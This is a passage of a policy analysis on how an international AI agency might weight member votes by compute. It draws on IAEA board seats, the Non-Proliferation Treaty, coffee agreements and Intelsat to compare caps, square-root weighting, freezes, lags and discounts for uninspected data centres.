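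Panama's change of position suggests that a state is easier to pressure when its influence comes from property that others own. If American ports had turned away Panamanian-flagged ships, owners who needed those ports could have registered their ships elsewhere. A small state that hosted foreign companies' data centres might be just as easy to pressure, particularly if it depended on one supplier for its chips.

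### Four ways to credit a data centre

A treaty that gave votes for "each member's compute" would be ambiguous in the same way as the phrase "ship-owning nations". Suppose an American company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and rents all of it to a French AI developer. The site has 5 of the world's 100 units of compute. The United States has 63 of the other 95, the Emirates 3, France 2 and all other countries 27.

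| Who gets credit for the data centre | United States | Emirates | France | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state where it stands | 63% | 8% | 2% | 27% |
| The owner's state | 68% | 3% | 2% | 27% |
| The state of the company renting it | 63% | 3% | 7% | 27% |
| The states that can switch it off, sharing equally | 65.5% | 5.5% | 2% | 27% |

If decisions need two thirds of the votes, the United States can make them alone under the rule that credits compute to the owner's state, but not under the other three rules. The choice of rule could therefore affect a state's voting power more than years of building compute would.

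*Location* is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit the site and count the chips. The Emirati government can send in police or cut off the electricity, so it has some power to make the operator obey the agency.

*Ownership* raises the problem that the Court wanted to avoid. The American company might own the site through an Emirati subsidiary and have shareholders in dozens of countries. If the agency looked only at the registered owner, the company could move five percentage points of the vote to another state by transferring the site to a new subsidiary there. Using the location of the parent company's headquarters instead would make this harder, but companies can move their headquarters too.

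*Renting* follows the company that decides what the chips do, so it comes closest to the activity an agency might want to restrain. But a lease can change hands much faster than a building. If the French developer left and an Emirati company took over the lease, the Emirates would immediately gain five points. Many cloud data centres also have thousands of customers, some renting chips for only an hour, and the agency would need confidential records to identify them.

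*The power to switch a data centre off* is closest to the Court's argument about enforcement. Here more than one state has that power, since the Emirates could cut the electricity and Washington could order the American company to stop work. The table splits the credit equally for no obvious reason, and each government would argue that its own control mattered more. If the chips could enforce agreed rules, like those Aarne and Petrie describe, the states that approve the rules might also have a claim to credit. An agency that could stop the chips itself might reasonably give the credit to nobody.

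### Which rule invites lax regulation

Crediting the host state gives governments the strongest reason to compete for actual data centres by regulating them lightly. Because delays cost developers so much, governments would compete largely on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the Emirates, not counting any delay from the war in Iran, and 24 in the United States. They advise offering faster reviews to projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy, so speed need not mean weak rules. But a government that also wanted votes would have less to gain from insisting on conditions, and might drop safety checks that slowed projects down.

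Crediting compute to the state where its owner is registered would invite a cheaper kind of competition, and the one most like an open ship registry. A state with no data centres could gain votes by offering low fees and light scrutiny to any company that put its chips in a local subsidiary's name, even though the state could not inspect those chips. The data centres might be no less safe, because the host states could still regulate them, but the agency would be giving influence to governments that could not carry out its decisions. States could gain votes from rental contracts in the same way if companies could sign them through subsidiaries.

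Foreign ports limit the harm that a careless ship registry can do, but a data centre never has to call at one. The nearest substitutes are countries that export chips, which can attach conditions to their sale, and foreign customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Neither can enter a data centre in another country and shut it down. The agency would need inspection rights of its own, and could give less weight to data centres it could not check.

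Crediting a data centre's compute to the states that can switch it off would encourage lax regulation the least, because a state would need real control to earn votes. It would also give governments a reason to demand remote shutdown powers over data centres abroad, which the host states would see as a threat. Some governments would probably rather give up the votes than reveal what they could shut down.

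For an agency that mainly enforces safety rules, the host state is probably the best choice of the four. Like a flag state, it has legal authority over the activity, and unlike many flag states, it has the equipment on its territory. But the United States would probably prefer the ownership rule.

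## Seats on the nuclear agency's board for the most advanced states

The maritime organisation used registered tonnage to help choose the members of one technical committee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Belfield's model for an AI agency, fills more than a third of the seats on its main governing body according to how advanced states are in nuclear technology. If giving advanced states influence ever led a government to build nuclear plants, we would expect to see it at the IAEA.

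### How a state gets a designated seat

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. It approves inspection agreements and can report states that break them to the UN Security Council. The General Conference, which includes every member of the agency, elects 22 of the governors for two-year terms. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 each year.

Article VI of the agency's Statute requires the Board to designate the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials, chiefly uranium. It also divides the world into eight areas. If none of the ten is in a given area, the most advanced member there gets a seat too. A nuclear programme too modest to qualify a member for a seat in Western Europe can therefore be enough in Africa.

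The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", and members have never agreed on how to measure it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board based on the agency's archives, describes two attempts. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of dividing up the seats, including by nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. Experts who started work in 1995 largely agreed on what to count but not on how much weight to give each item.

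In practice the Board fills the designated seats by judgement and habit. Countries that already hold these seats take part in the decision, and most are chosen again each year. In 1969 the American delegate referred to "11 de facto permanent members".

### The founders write the formula

In 1955 the United States circulated a draft that proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, and five to other leading producers and contributors. The other six would be filled by election. Israel complained that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body.

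Twelve countries met in Washington in 1956 to revise the draft. Belgium, which then controlled the Congo's uranium, argued that producers should have seats by right, because there would be no agency without them. Burma feared a monopoly by a few countries. Egypt, which was not one of the twelve, argued that any state claiming a seat for its superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

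The final text gave the board 23 members. Ten seats went to the most advanced states, either globally or within their regions. Two rotated among four smaller uranium producers (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), and one went to a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the remaining ten.

The twelve states that negotiated the formula benefited from it. Eleven of them held designated seats on the first Board, and the twelfth, Belgium, was in the rotation for uranium producers. Only Japan and Sweden got designated seats without having taken part in the negotiations. Even India, despite its warnings, had been the first to suggest the eight areas, one of which was South Asia, where it had no serious rival.

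South Africa needed a favorable definition of "most advanced" more than most states did, because it was already isolated at the United Nations over apartheid and could not expect the General Conference to elect it. Möser (2024), in *Into the Cold War*, quotes the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's finding that South African diplomats got "the production of source materials" into the definition, which practically guaranteed their country a seat. South Africa had been extracting uranium commercially since 1952, mainly for American and British weapons, so the diplomats were fitting the rule to an existing industry.

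### Adding seats instead of competing for them

Members have mostly dealt with demands for a place on the Board by enlarging it.

| Amendment | Designated | Elected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Statute, 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| In force 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| In force 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| China's seat, from 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Adopted 1999, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 |

African countries prompted the first enlargement. They believed the founders had promised Africa and the Middle East two elected seats, but in 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt and rejected Morocco. In 1961 it voted to add seats for the area, but at the same session it again elected no African country. The Board then let Ghana and Tunisia attend but not vote.

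The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 led to the next enlargement, because it would subject states without nuclear weapons to much more inspection. Italy, which had sat on the Board only as an elected member, proposed adding both designated and elected seats. A version of its plan, which raised the number of "most advanced" places from five to nine, passed by 54 votes to nine in 1970. When it took effect in 1973, Italy and West Germany both got designated seats. Each had a substantial nuclear programme by then, but they got their seats because the number of places had increased.

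Other countries tried to change the test. In 1969 Belgium, which had lost the Congo's uranium and was starting to build nuclear power stations, wanted to count installed generating capacity and fuel plants instead. In 1982 Spain proposed that designated seats go to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. Neither proposal passed. Under Spain's rule, a government could have worked out how many reactors it needed for a seat, which it can't do under the current, vaguer wording.

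When China joined in 1984, the Board recommended adding a tenth "most advanced" place without discussion, so no existing member had to give up its place. By then, members had spent seven years arguing over extra elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. They agreed in 1999 on a Board of 43, but by 2025 only 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted the amendment.

Designated seats have become more valuable as the share of members on the Board has fallen. The first Board had seats for 23 of 60 members, and today's has seats for 35 of about 180. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years on average for a turn, compared with under six elsewhere. A seat renewed every year would be very valuable to a country in one of those areas.

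### Egypt replaces South Africa

In September 1976, the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's designation as a member. Its resolution, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 1976), said that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. South Africa replied the same day, in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (IAEA, 1976), that the Statute allowed the Board to consider only a state's technology, uranium production and location.

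In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa. The choice was hard to defend on technical grounds. Egypt had a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, while South Africa had a 20-megawatt research reactor, one of the world's largest uranium industries and a pilot enrichment plant, and was about to build two large power reactors. At the next General Conference, the South African delegate called the decision illegal and said that nobody had even suggested that South Africa failed the test of being most advanced, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978).

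Liberia had made much the same argument about the word "largest" in 1959, and the International Court of Justice had agreed. No court ruled on South Africa's complaint. South Africa remained a member of the agency and regained the seat after apartheid ended.

The same delegate assured the conference that South Africa had no intention of developing a nuclear explosive, but the country went on to build six bombs. The Board had removed South Africa over its racial policies rather than its weapons programme, and had done so by declaring a less advanced country more advanced. If the Board will apply its rule this loosely, a state cannot rely on the rule for a seat and is less likely to spend money trying to earn one.

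In Latin America, Brazil and Argentina settled their rivalry more quietly, by sharing the designated seat. Mayhew's lists of members show Brazil in that seat in 1957 and 1973 and Argentina in 1963. Each time, the other country held an elected seat. Sharing worked because both countries could sit on the Board at once. It was also much easier than a race for first place, which would not have been surprising given their growing nuclear programmes and suspicion of each other's intentions.

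### Whether anyone built reactors to win a seat

There is no good evidence that any government started a nuclear programme to get onto the Board. Some governments that already had programmes cared about their rank, and in a few cases people cited a Board seat as a reason to build more.

South Africa is the obvious state to examine for signs that a Board seat encouraged nuclear development, since it had worked so hard for the seat. Its cabinet approved a nuclear research programme in 1959, two years after it joined the Board. But Möser gives other reasons for the programme's growth. The United States no longer needed as much foreign uranium, so South Africa wanted new customers and hoped to earn more by enriching the ore itself. It also feared that foreign suppliers would cut off its reactor fuel, and its leaders liked to present nuclear science as proof of white South Africa's modernity.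 The programme also continued after South Africa lost the seat. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984) describes one power reactor in operation at Koeberg and a larger enrichment plant under construction. This is only weak evidence that the seat was not a motive, because a government with so many other reasons to continue would have done so even if it had once valued the seat.

Australia comes closer to an example of a state building a reactor for the sake of rank. It had held the designated seat for Southeast Asia and the Pacific since 1957, and its main research reactor was aging. In September 1997 the government announced a 20-megawatt replacement costing 286.4 million Australian dollars. Green Left's *Does Australia need a new nuclear reactor?* reported that one "national interest" argument for the reactor concerned the country's place on the Board. Green Left opposed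 the project, but officials did link the reactor to Australia's standing in nuclear diplomacy. A Senate committee examined their claims in Parliament of Australia's *The New Research Reactor* and found that the government had made no conclusive or compelling case for building it.

The reactor also had other uses, such as making medical isotopes and supporting research. If these were worth, hypothetically, 280 million dollars to the government, the seat and any other benefits would have needed to be worth only 6.4 million more to justify the project. It is not known whether the seat changed Australia's decision. At most, it helped to justify replacing a reactor in a country that had operated one for decades.

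The argument has also come up in South Africa. An opinion piece on Africa Energy Portal warned that the country could lose its seat if Egypt or another African state began generating nuclear electricity. The warning came from a commentator rather than a minister, and Egypt, which had signed a contract for 4,800 megawatts of nuclear power, had an obvious use for the electricity. But the piece shows how the rule lets supporters of a nuclear programme present a neighbour's reactors as a threat to their own country's influence.

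Uranium production, the part of the test that would be easiest to increase, has not guaranteed influence either. Kazakhstan produces about two fifths of the world's uranium, more than any other country. Yet in 2021 it complained that it had been trying for 30 years to join an area group, which a country must do before it can stand for election to the Board. The Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

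### A prize for rank, not size

The best reason not to expect designated seats to encourage more building is that a country ranked among the ten most advanced gets one vote, and would still have one vote if it doubled its nuclear industry. Compute-weighted voting would give a country more voting power for every additional unit of compute.

Suppose an AI agency gave one seat each to the two members with the most compute. In the earlier four-member example, A (60 units) and B (25) would get the seats. A would gain no extra seat by adding another unit. C, with 10 units, would need 16 more to overtake B, which would cost $240 billion at $15 billion each. D would need 21 more. No member would build compute just to win a seat unless the seat was worth hundreds of billions of dollars to it.

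If C had 24 units, two more would put it ahead of B, and B would have a strong reason to respond. Cement makers close to an allowance threshold behaved similarly, but their thresholds were fixed. Here the threshold is a rival's holding, so it rises whenever the rival builds. A rule based on rank would not affect most states, but it would push a few close rivals to compete. An agency that measured compute precisely could make such a race worse, because B and C would always know exactly how far apart they were.

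The IAEA has avoided this partly because its test for the most advanced states is vague and partly because it has found room for states that lost out. An AI agency could make room for such states more easily than it could keep its test vague.

The nuclear seats also reward civil technology rather than weapons. In 1969 Pakistan argued that if the Board had to have permanent members, only states with nuclear weapons could claim that status, but the argument got little support. India had held a designated seat since 1957, and it neither gained nor lost a seat because of its 1974 nuclear test.

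Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. South Africa's pilot plant did both. A government that gained rank by mastering enrichment would also gain the means to break the agency's rules. Giving votes for chips would have the same fault under a limit on training runs, since the chips that earned a government votes could also be used to exceed the limit.

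### The 1967 line between nuclear powers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country that joins must promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material.

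The treaty lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons for now and also gives them a permanent veto over amendments. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that has joined and every party that sits on the IAEA Board at the time. Other countries therefore have a veto while they are on the Board, which makes a designated seat more valuable, though the parties have never amended the treaty.

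Without the cutoff date, a country could have tested a weapon and then joined the treaty as a nuclear power. India could have done so after 1974 and Pakistan after 1998, keeping their bombs and gaining the veto. The cutoff removed that reward. Countries also couldn't rush to test a weapon in time, because the date had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union presented their identical drafts in August 1967.

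No one can say how many tests the cutoff date prevented. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested anyway, and Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Fear of their neighbours or of larger powers mattered far more to these governments than their legal status. The date may have mattered more to countries that gave weapons up. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined as non-nuclear states and sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. None of them could have joined and kept the weapons. But they also wanted trade, aid and security assurances, so the date was at most one influence among several.

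India has long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is discriminatory, since it gives lasting privileges to the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before its cut-off date. China had tested its first bomb little more than two years before that date. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but nearly six decades later all of them still have nuclear weapons, which makes India's complaint hard to answer on grounds of fairness.

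The argument is less persuasive as a claim about incentives. None of the five could have tested a nuclear weapon to gain status under a treaty that nobody had drafted yet. The UN Charter assigned their permanent seats on the Security Council in June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test, so they did not get those seats for having the bomb either.

The treaty's 1967 cut-off removed a reason to test late, but it may still have affected what governments expect when a new technology appears. A government could conclude from the cut-off that it should build a powerful technology before anyone negotiates limits on it, because early builders may get to keep what they have. In Costello and Grainger's model, expectations alone are enough to start the race.

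India eventually got much of what it wanted outside the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, exempted it from a rule against supplying countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. India could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Other governments could reward India in this way even though the treaty's cut-off date kept it from becoming a recognised nuclear power.

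### Seats for large chemical industries

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons ties seats to industry more explicitly. Its Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention reserves 16 of the seats, as a rule, for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Western countries have five of these seats, Asia four, Africa and Latin America three each, and Eastern Europe one.

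The Chemical Weapons Convention uses internationally published data on chemical industries to allocate some council seats, so the choice is easier to check than a judgement about who is "most advanced". Regional groups may also take other factors into account. The rule makes sense because countries with large chemical industries have more plants for the organisation to inspect and so bear more of the burden.

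A government is unlikely to expand its chemical industry to win one of 41 votes, because the money and jobs the industry brings are much stronger reasons to expand it. Even if one did, it would do the organisation little harm, because the convention restricts weapons and certain dangerous chemicals, not the total output of paint, plastics and fertiliser. The convention also reserved no seats for countries with stockpiles of chemical weapons, and it required them to destroy those stockpiles. An AI agency could separate industry from danger in much the same way if it policed only unsafe use, but not if it capped total compute.

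## Capping, compressing or freezing the weights

The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies give each state on their boards one vote, however large its industry grows. An AI agency could keep votes tied to compute and still weaken the incentive to build more compute by capping any one member's share of the votes, compressing the differences between members, or freezing everyone's share at its level on a past date. The four-member agency, where A has 60 units, B 25, C 10 and D 5, shows how much each change would achieve.

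### A limit on any one member's share

Suppose no member may hold more than 30% of the votes, and the agency divides any surplus among the other members in proportion to their compute. A drops to 30%, which leaves 70% for the other three. B owns 25 of their 40 units of compute and would get nearly 44%, so B is also capped at 30%. C and D split the remaining 40% two to one.

A and B now gain no votes from another unit. They also lose little by having fewer, since A could scrap 48 of its 60 units and still have 30% of the votes. A no longer gains votes when a rival loses chips, so the cap removes that motive for export controls too.

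C and D, however, are left competing with each other for 40% of the votes. If *c* and *d* are their holdings, D's marginal vote gain is

0.4 × *c*/(*c* + *d*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.4 × 10/15<sup>2</sup>

or about 1.8 percentage points per unit, nearly twice the 0.95 it gets without a cap. C's gain hardly changes. C reaches the cap when it has three times as much compute as D, and must then add three units for every one that D adds to stay there.

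The result depends on what happens to the surplus. The table gives each member's vote share, then the percentage points it would gain from one more unit.

| Member | No cap | Surplus shared by compute | Surplus shared equally | Surplus lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 0.40 | 30%, 0 | 30%, 0 | 42.9%, 0.24 |
| B | 25%, 0.75 | 30%, 0 | 30%, 0 | 35.7%, 0.77 |
| C | 10%, 0.90 | 26.7%, 0.89 | 22.5%, 0.48 | 14.3%, 1.16 |
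| D | 5%, 0.95 | 13.3%, 1.78 | 17.5%, 0.53 | 7.1%, 1.30 |

If the surplus lapses, the cap is a poor remedy. A casts 30 votes and the others have only 40, so A has 43% of the votes that count. A also keeps more than half of its old incentive to add units, because when it adds one, its own votes stay at 30 while everyone else's shrink as a share of the larger total.

Equal sharing works much better, because most of what C and D receive no longer depends on their own compute. But a state with a single chip would get as large a share of the surplus as D, so the scheme would attract very small members.

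Under a cap, extra votes may also add no voting power. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, any three of the four members can win under either rule for sharing the surplus, but no two can. D then has as much voting power as A and would gain no more by adding chips. If decisions need a simple majority and the surplus is shared by compute, D has no power until it overtakes C, which then loses all of its power. The cap would therefore give small members a strong reason to race in the second case but none in the first.

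### Caps on coffee and satellite votes

The International Coffee Organization has capped its members' votes for decades. Exporting members share 1,000 votes and importing members share another 1,000. Each member gets five basic votes, and the rest are divided according to trade. The *Accord international de 1983 sur le Café* (1983) limited each member to 400 votes, and the *International Coffee Agreement 2001* (2001) kept that limit. The 2007 agreement, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2019), raised it to just under two thirds of the votes in a member's category. The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022) keeps the higher limit.

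The cap still reduces the European Union's voting power. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026), the European Union accounts for 82% of importing members' coffee imports but has 666 of their 1,000 votes. Without the cap it would have about 795, enough to reach the 70% majority among importers on its own. The surplus goes to the other importers in proportion to their trade, which gives Japan 99 votes instead of 59. Importing an extra million bags a year would bring Japan about nine more votes, compared with seven without the cap, and would bring the European Union none. When Russia and Tunisia lost their voting rights over unpaid dues, their 95 votes went to the four other small importers.

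The coffee agreements also show that a very large member will accept a cap on its votes if it keeps a veto. In the early 1960s the United States drank about half the world's coffee. The Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965) assured senators that 400 of the importers' votes were enough to protect American interests, because nearly all important decisions needed two thirds of the importers. Five senators dissented, complaining that the country had only a fifth of all the votes on changes to export quotas, but the majority cared more about being able to block decisions.

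Intelsat members made a similar bargain. Forethought reports that the United States could never have fallen below 50.5% of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, but was limited to 40% under the permanent ones of 1973, however much it used the satellites. The voting article, which the Japanese space agency reproduces in *Article IX*, divides any excess over 40% equally among the other governors. It also limits the veto that 40% would otherwise give, because a proposal passes either with two thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, however many votes they hold. A government at the cap therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

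In the four-member agency, A would almost certainly refuse a 30% cap, because B, C and D could then pass decisions that need a two-thirds majority without it. It might accept a 40% cap, which would leave it a veto over those decisions. C and D would welcome the lower cap, and B would too unless it hoped to become the leader.

If every state joined and votes followed the location of chips, a 40% cap would require the United States to give up votes while giving China, its main rival, a stronger incentive to add compute. On Epoch AI's figures, the US share of votes would fall from about 72% to 40%, and China's would rise from about 10% to 21%. Adding 1% of today's total compute would gain China about 1.4 percentage points of the vote, up from 0.9 without the cap.

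### Votes by the square root of compute

Compression reduces the gap between large and small members without a sharp limit. The IMF's exponent of 0.95 does this so gently that it would take A only from 60% to 58.4%. Taking the square root is much stronger. If *S* is the sum of all members' square roots, a member with *x* units has a vote share of √*x*/*S*, and its marginal vote gain is

(*S* − √*x*) / (2√*x* × *S*<sup>2</sup>)

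The four square roots are 7.75, 5, 3.16 and 2.24, which add up to 18.14.

| Member | Vote share | Gain from one more unit | Gain without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42.7% | 0.20 points | 0.40 points |
| B | 27.6% | 0.40 points | 0.75 points |
| C | 17.4% | 0.72 points | 0.90 points |
| D | 12.3% | 1.08 points | 0.95 points |

Everyone except D has less reason to build, and A's incentive falls by half. If A stood still while the others grew by 20%, it would lose 2.2 points instead of 4.4. D would lose slightly more than before if it did the same.

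A would find square-root weighting easier to accept than a 30% cap. It loses 17 points but can still block any two-thirds decision. To pass one, it needs either B, or C and D together. B gains a little, while C and D gain a lot and would accept. States with no compute would be indifferent, since the square root of zero is zero. They would do better with basic votes like those in the coffee agreements.

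### Why these rules reward splitting up

Square-root weighting gives several small members more votes than one large member with the same total. If A split into four members with 15 units each, their square roots would add up to 15.5 and they would hold 59.8% of the votes, regaining almost all of the share A lost to compression. Under the 30% cap, A could get back to 60% by splitting into just two members with 30 units each.

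Countries often argue over who counts as a member, though they rarely break up to gain votes. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate United Nations seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which were then Soviet republics. The European Union poses the same problem today. Suppose B is the Union and its 25 units are spread evenly over 27 countries. Under a square-root rule, those countries would have 66% of the votes if they voted separately, compared with 27.6% as one member. The real figure would be lower because a few countries have most of Europe's data centres. Even so, the American government would surely insist on a single European member.

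Under the 1983 and 2001 coffee agreements, the European Community had no votes of its own but could cast its member states' votes together. The limit of 400 votes applied to each state, so the bloc could exceed it. The 2007 agreement made the Community one member with one set of basic votes. It also raised the cap, probably because a limit of 400 would have greatly restricted the votes of such a large importer.

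Large states could get some of the same benefit without splitting, by placing chips in friendly states. If A moved five units to D, their combined share would stay at 65% under plain compute-weighted voting but rise from 55% to 56.4% under the square-root rule. They would gain most under the 30% cap with the surplus shared in proportion to compute, because A would lose nothing and D's share would rise from 13.3% to 20%. Both rules would therefore encourage members to spread out their advanced chips, even if the agency wanted to keep them in a few well-inspected places.

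A capped member can also exceed its limit by casting another member's votes by proxy. The 1983 and 2001 coffee agreements allowed this and did not count proxy votes toward the limit. With D's proxy, A would cast 43.3% of the votes despite a 30% cap.

### Freezing shares at a past date

The agency could instead fix the four members' vote shares at 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, based on their holdings on a date before anyone had heard of the rule. No member would then lose votes by not adding compute, or gain votes by keeping chips from a rival. If everyone believed that the date would hold, the marginal vote gain from another unit of compute would be zero for all four.

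Suppose an agency freezes votes at each member's initial share of compute. A, B and D then double their compute each year, while C triples its own. After only three years, C has 270 units and B has 200, but B still has two and a half times as many votes. C owns 27% of the members' compute and has 10% of the votes. Its complaint would be like China's about its IMF votes or India's about the 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states.

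Admitting new members would create problems even sooner. If the agency gave a new member votes for the compute it had on the day it joined, states outside would have a reason to build more compute before joining. If the agency instead counted compute as of the original date, a state that had built its data centres since then would get almost no votes and might prefer to stay outside the agency and its limits.

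Members may also agree from the start that a freeze is temporary. According to the Senate Finance Committee, the first coffee agreement, signed in 1962, fixed exporters' shares of the total export quota through 1965, when members could agree on new shares. A country that wanted a larger share knew about three years in advance when it could seek one.

Scheduled revisions could produce a worse race than continual updating. Suppose every member's compute triples each year, as the world's stock did in 2025. With yearly updating, a unit bought now gives C 0.9 points in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third, as growth dilutes it. Over five years, these yearly gains add up to about 1.3. If the agency recounts only every five years, a unit bought just before the count gives C 0.9 points in each of the five years, which adds up to 4.5. Members would have little reason to buy compute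 for votes in most years and a very strong reason just before each count, when some would rent chips for the day.

The agency could avoid that rush by choosing each new date only after it had passed. But any day might then count, so members would have some reason to build all the time.

A would gladly accept a freeze, which would preserve its 60% of the votes whatever its rivals did. Among real states, the United States would probably like a freeze best. C would refuse if it expected to grow faster than the others, as China and the Gulf states might. D would accept only if it had no plans to catch up.

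### Lags and rolling averages

Votes could follow compute after a lag, as a compromise between freezing the weights and updating them continually. Åhman and colleagues proposed a ten-year rule of this kind for power plants. The table uses the earlier example, in which the votes from C's next unit were worth $0.9 billion. It assumes that C discounts later benefits at 10% a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today.

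| Rule | Value to C of the votes from its next unit |
|---|---|
| Votes follow current compute | $0.90 billion |
| Three-year lag | $0.68 billion |
| Ten-year lag | $0.35 billion |
| Ten-year lag that C gives an even chance of surviving | $0.17 billion |
| Frozen date, with an even chance of a switch to today's holdings in five years | $0.28 billion |
| Frozen date that C fully trusts | $0 |

Even the largest of these sums is a small discount on a unit that costs $15 billion. A long lag cuts the discount to about 2% of the price, and a minister who expects to leave office in four years may ignore it altogether. The freeze works better than a lag only if states trust it to last. If C thinks the freeze has an even chance of ending in five years, the freeze leaves C a larger incentive than a ten-year lag that C thinks is equally likely to fail.

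Long lags fit AI badly, however. An agency that used a ten-year lag in 2026 would count the chips of 2016, before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. Latecomers would object almost as strongly as they would to a freeze. A three-year lag would be easier to defend, but it would remove only a quarter of the incentive.

A rolling average is less strict than it seems. Votes in the International Coffee Organization follow average trade over the four preceding calendar years, which does prevent sudden swings. The organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025) shows Tunisia importing 536,000 bags in 2022, 219,000 in 2023 and 675,000 in 2024. If votes had followed a single year's imports, Tunisia would have lost most of its proportional votes and then regained them.

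For a country that keeps what it buys, though, averaging mostly delays the reward. If everyone's compute triples each year and the agency averages over four years, C's next unit brings 0.61 points in the first year instead of 0.9, but more in later years than it would without averaging. The five-year total is about 1.3 points either way. Averaging would stop a member from gaining much by renting chips just for the count, but would barely discourage it from building and running a data centre. Rising states would probably accept averaging for that reason, and leading states would have little to fear from it either.

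### What members would get for giving up chips

If an agency has to limit compute, it may need some members to shut down chips they already have. The table shows how A's votes would change if A alone scrapped 10 of its 60 units, and how C's would change if C alone scrapped 2 of its 10.

| Rule | Change for A | Change for C |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-weighted voting | −4.4 points | −1.8 points |
| 30% cap, surplus shared by compute | 0 | −2.1 points |
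| Square root | −2.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Frozen shares | 0 | 0 |

The cap protects A, which has the most to give up, but increases the penalty C faces for restraint. Taking square roots reduces the penalty for both without removing it. A trusted freeze removes it for everyone, but locks in a distribution of votes that rising states may not accept.

At best, capping, compressing or freezing the weights removes the voting reward for adding compute. That would be a real improvement for an agency that limits total compute, because members could cut back without losing influence. But they would still lose the profits and military strength that the chips brought, and would gain no votes to compensate. These formulas would help an agency that polices only unsafe use even less, because they count a carefully inspected data centre and a secretive one the same way.

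## Discounting compute that is not under safeguards

An agency could treat the two data centres differently by giving full credit only for compute it can check. Compute is safeguarded if a member has declared it and opened it to the agency's agreed checks. All other compute is unsafeguarded. A member with *s* safeguarded units and *u* unsafeguarded ones would have

*s* + *du*

votes, where *d* is a number from 0 to 1 that the members agree on. If *d* is 1, this is ordinary compute-weighted voting. If *d* is 0, unsafeguarded chips earn nothing.

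### Opening old chips or buying new ones

Suppose *d* is 0.25. A has opened half of its 60 units to checks, B has opened none of its 25, and C and D have opened all of theirs. A has 30 + 0.25 × 30 votes, or 37.5. B has 6.25, C has 10 and D has 5, for a total of 58.75. B's share is 10.6%, down from 25% without the discount.

| What B does | B's votes | All votes | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25 | 58.75 | 10.6% |
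| Builds 25 more units and keeps everything closed | 12.5 | 65 | 19.2% |
| Opens its existing 25 units | 25 | 77.5 | 32.3% |
| Keeps its 25 units closed and builds 25 open ones | 31.25 | 83.75 | 37.3% |
| Opens its 25 units and builds 25 more open ones | 50 | 102.5 | 48.8% |

B gains 21.6 percentage points by opening its existing chips. Doubling its stock in secret would gain it only 8.6 points and cost $375 billion, at $15 billion a unit. If control of the agency were worth $100 billion to B, B would open its chips as long as keeping them secret was worth less than about $21.6 billion.

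B would gain voting power too. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, A can at first pass anything with the support of any one other member, so B's vote matters no more than D's. Once B opens its chips to safeguards, A needs either B or both C and D.

A could respond by opening its other 30 units, which would return the four members to 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. This race would help the agency, because each step puts more chips under inspection. It must also end, since no member can open more chips than it has.

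The last two rows of the table show the rule's flaw. New units count in full if they are open, so B can go from 32.3% to 48.8% by building. It can even gain more by building open chips while keeping its old ones secret than by opening the old ones.

At first, the discount strengthens the incentive to build open data centres. Closed chips count for little, so there are fewer votes in total and each new open unit carries a larger share of them. B gains 1.5 points from its first new open unit, compared with 0.75 under plain compute-weighted voting. As members open their chips, the gain falls towards 0.75, so the incentive never disappears.

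The discount therefore changes what kind of data centre members build, but still rewards them for building. That would be enough for an agency that polices only unsafe use. It would also help an agency that limits training runs, because members would find it harder to misuse inspected chips. But an agency that had to limit total compute would still be giving members more votes for adding compute.

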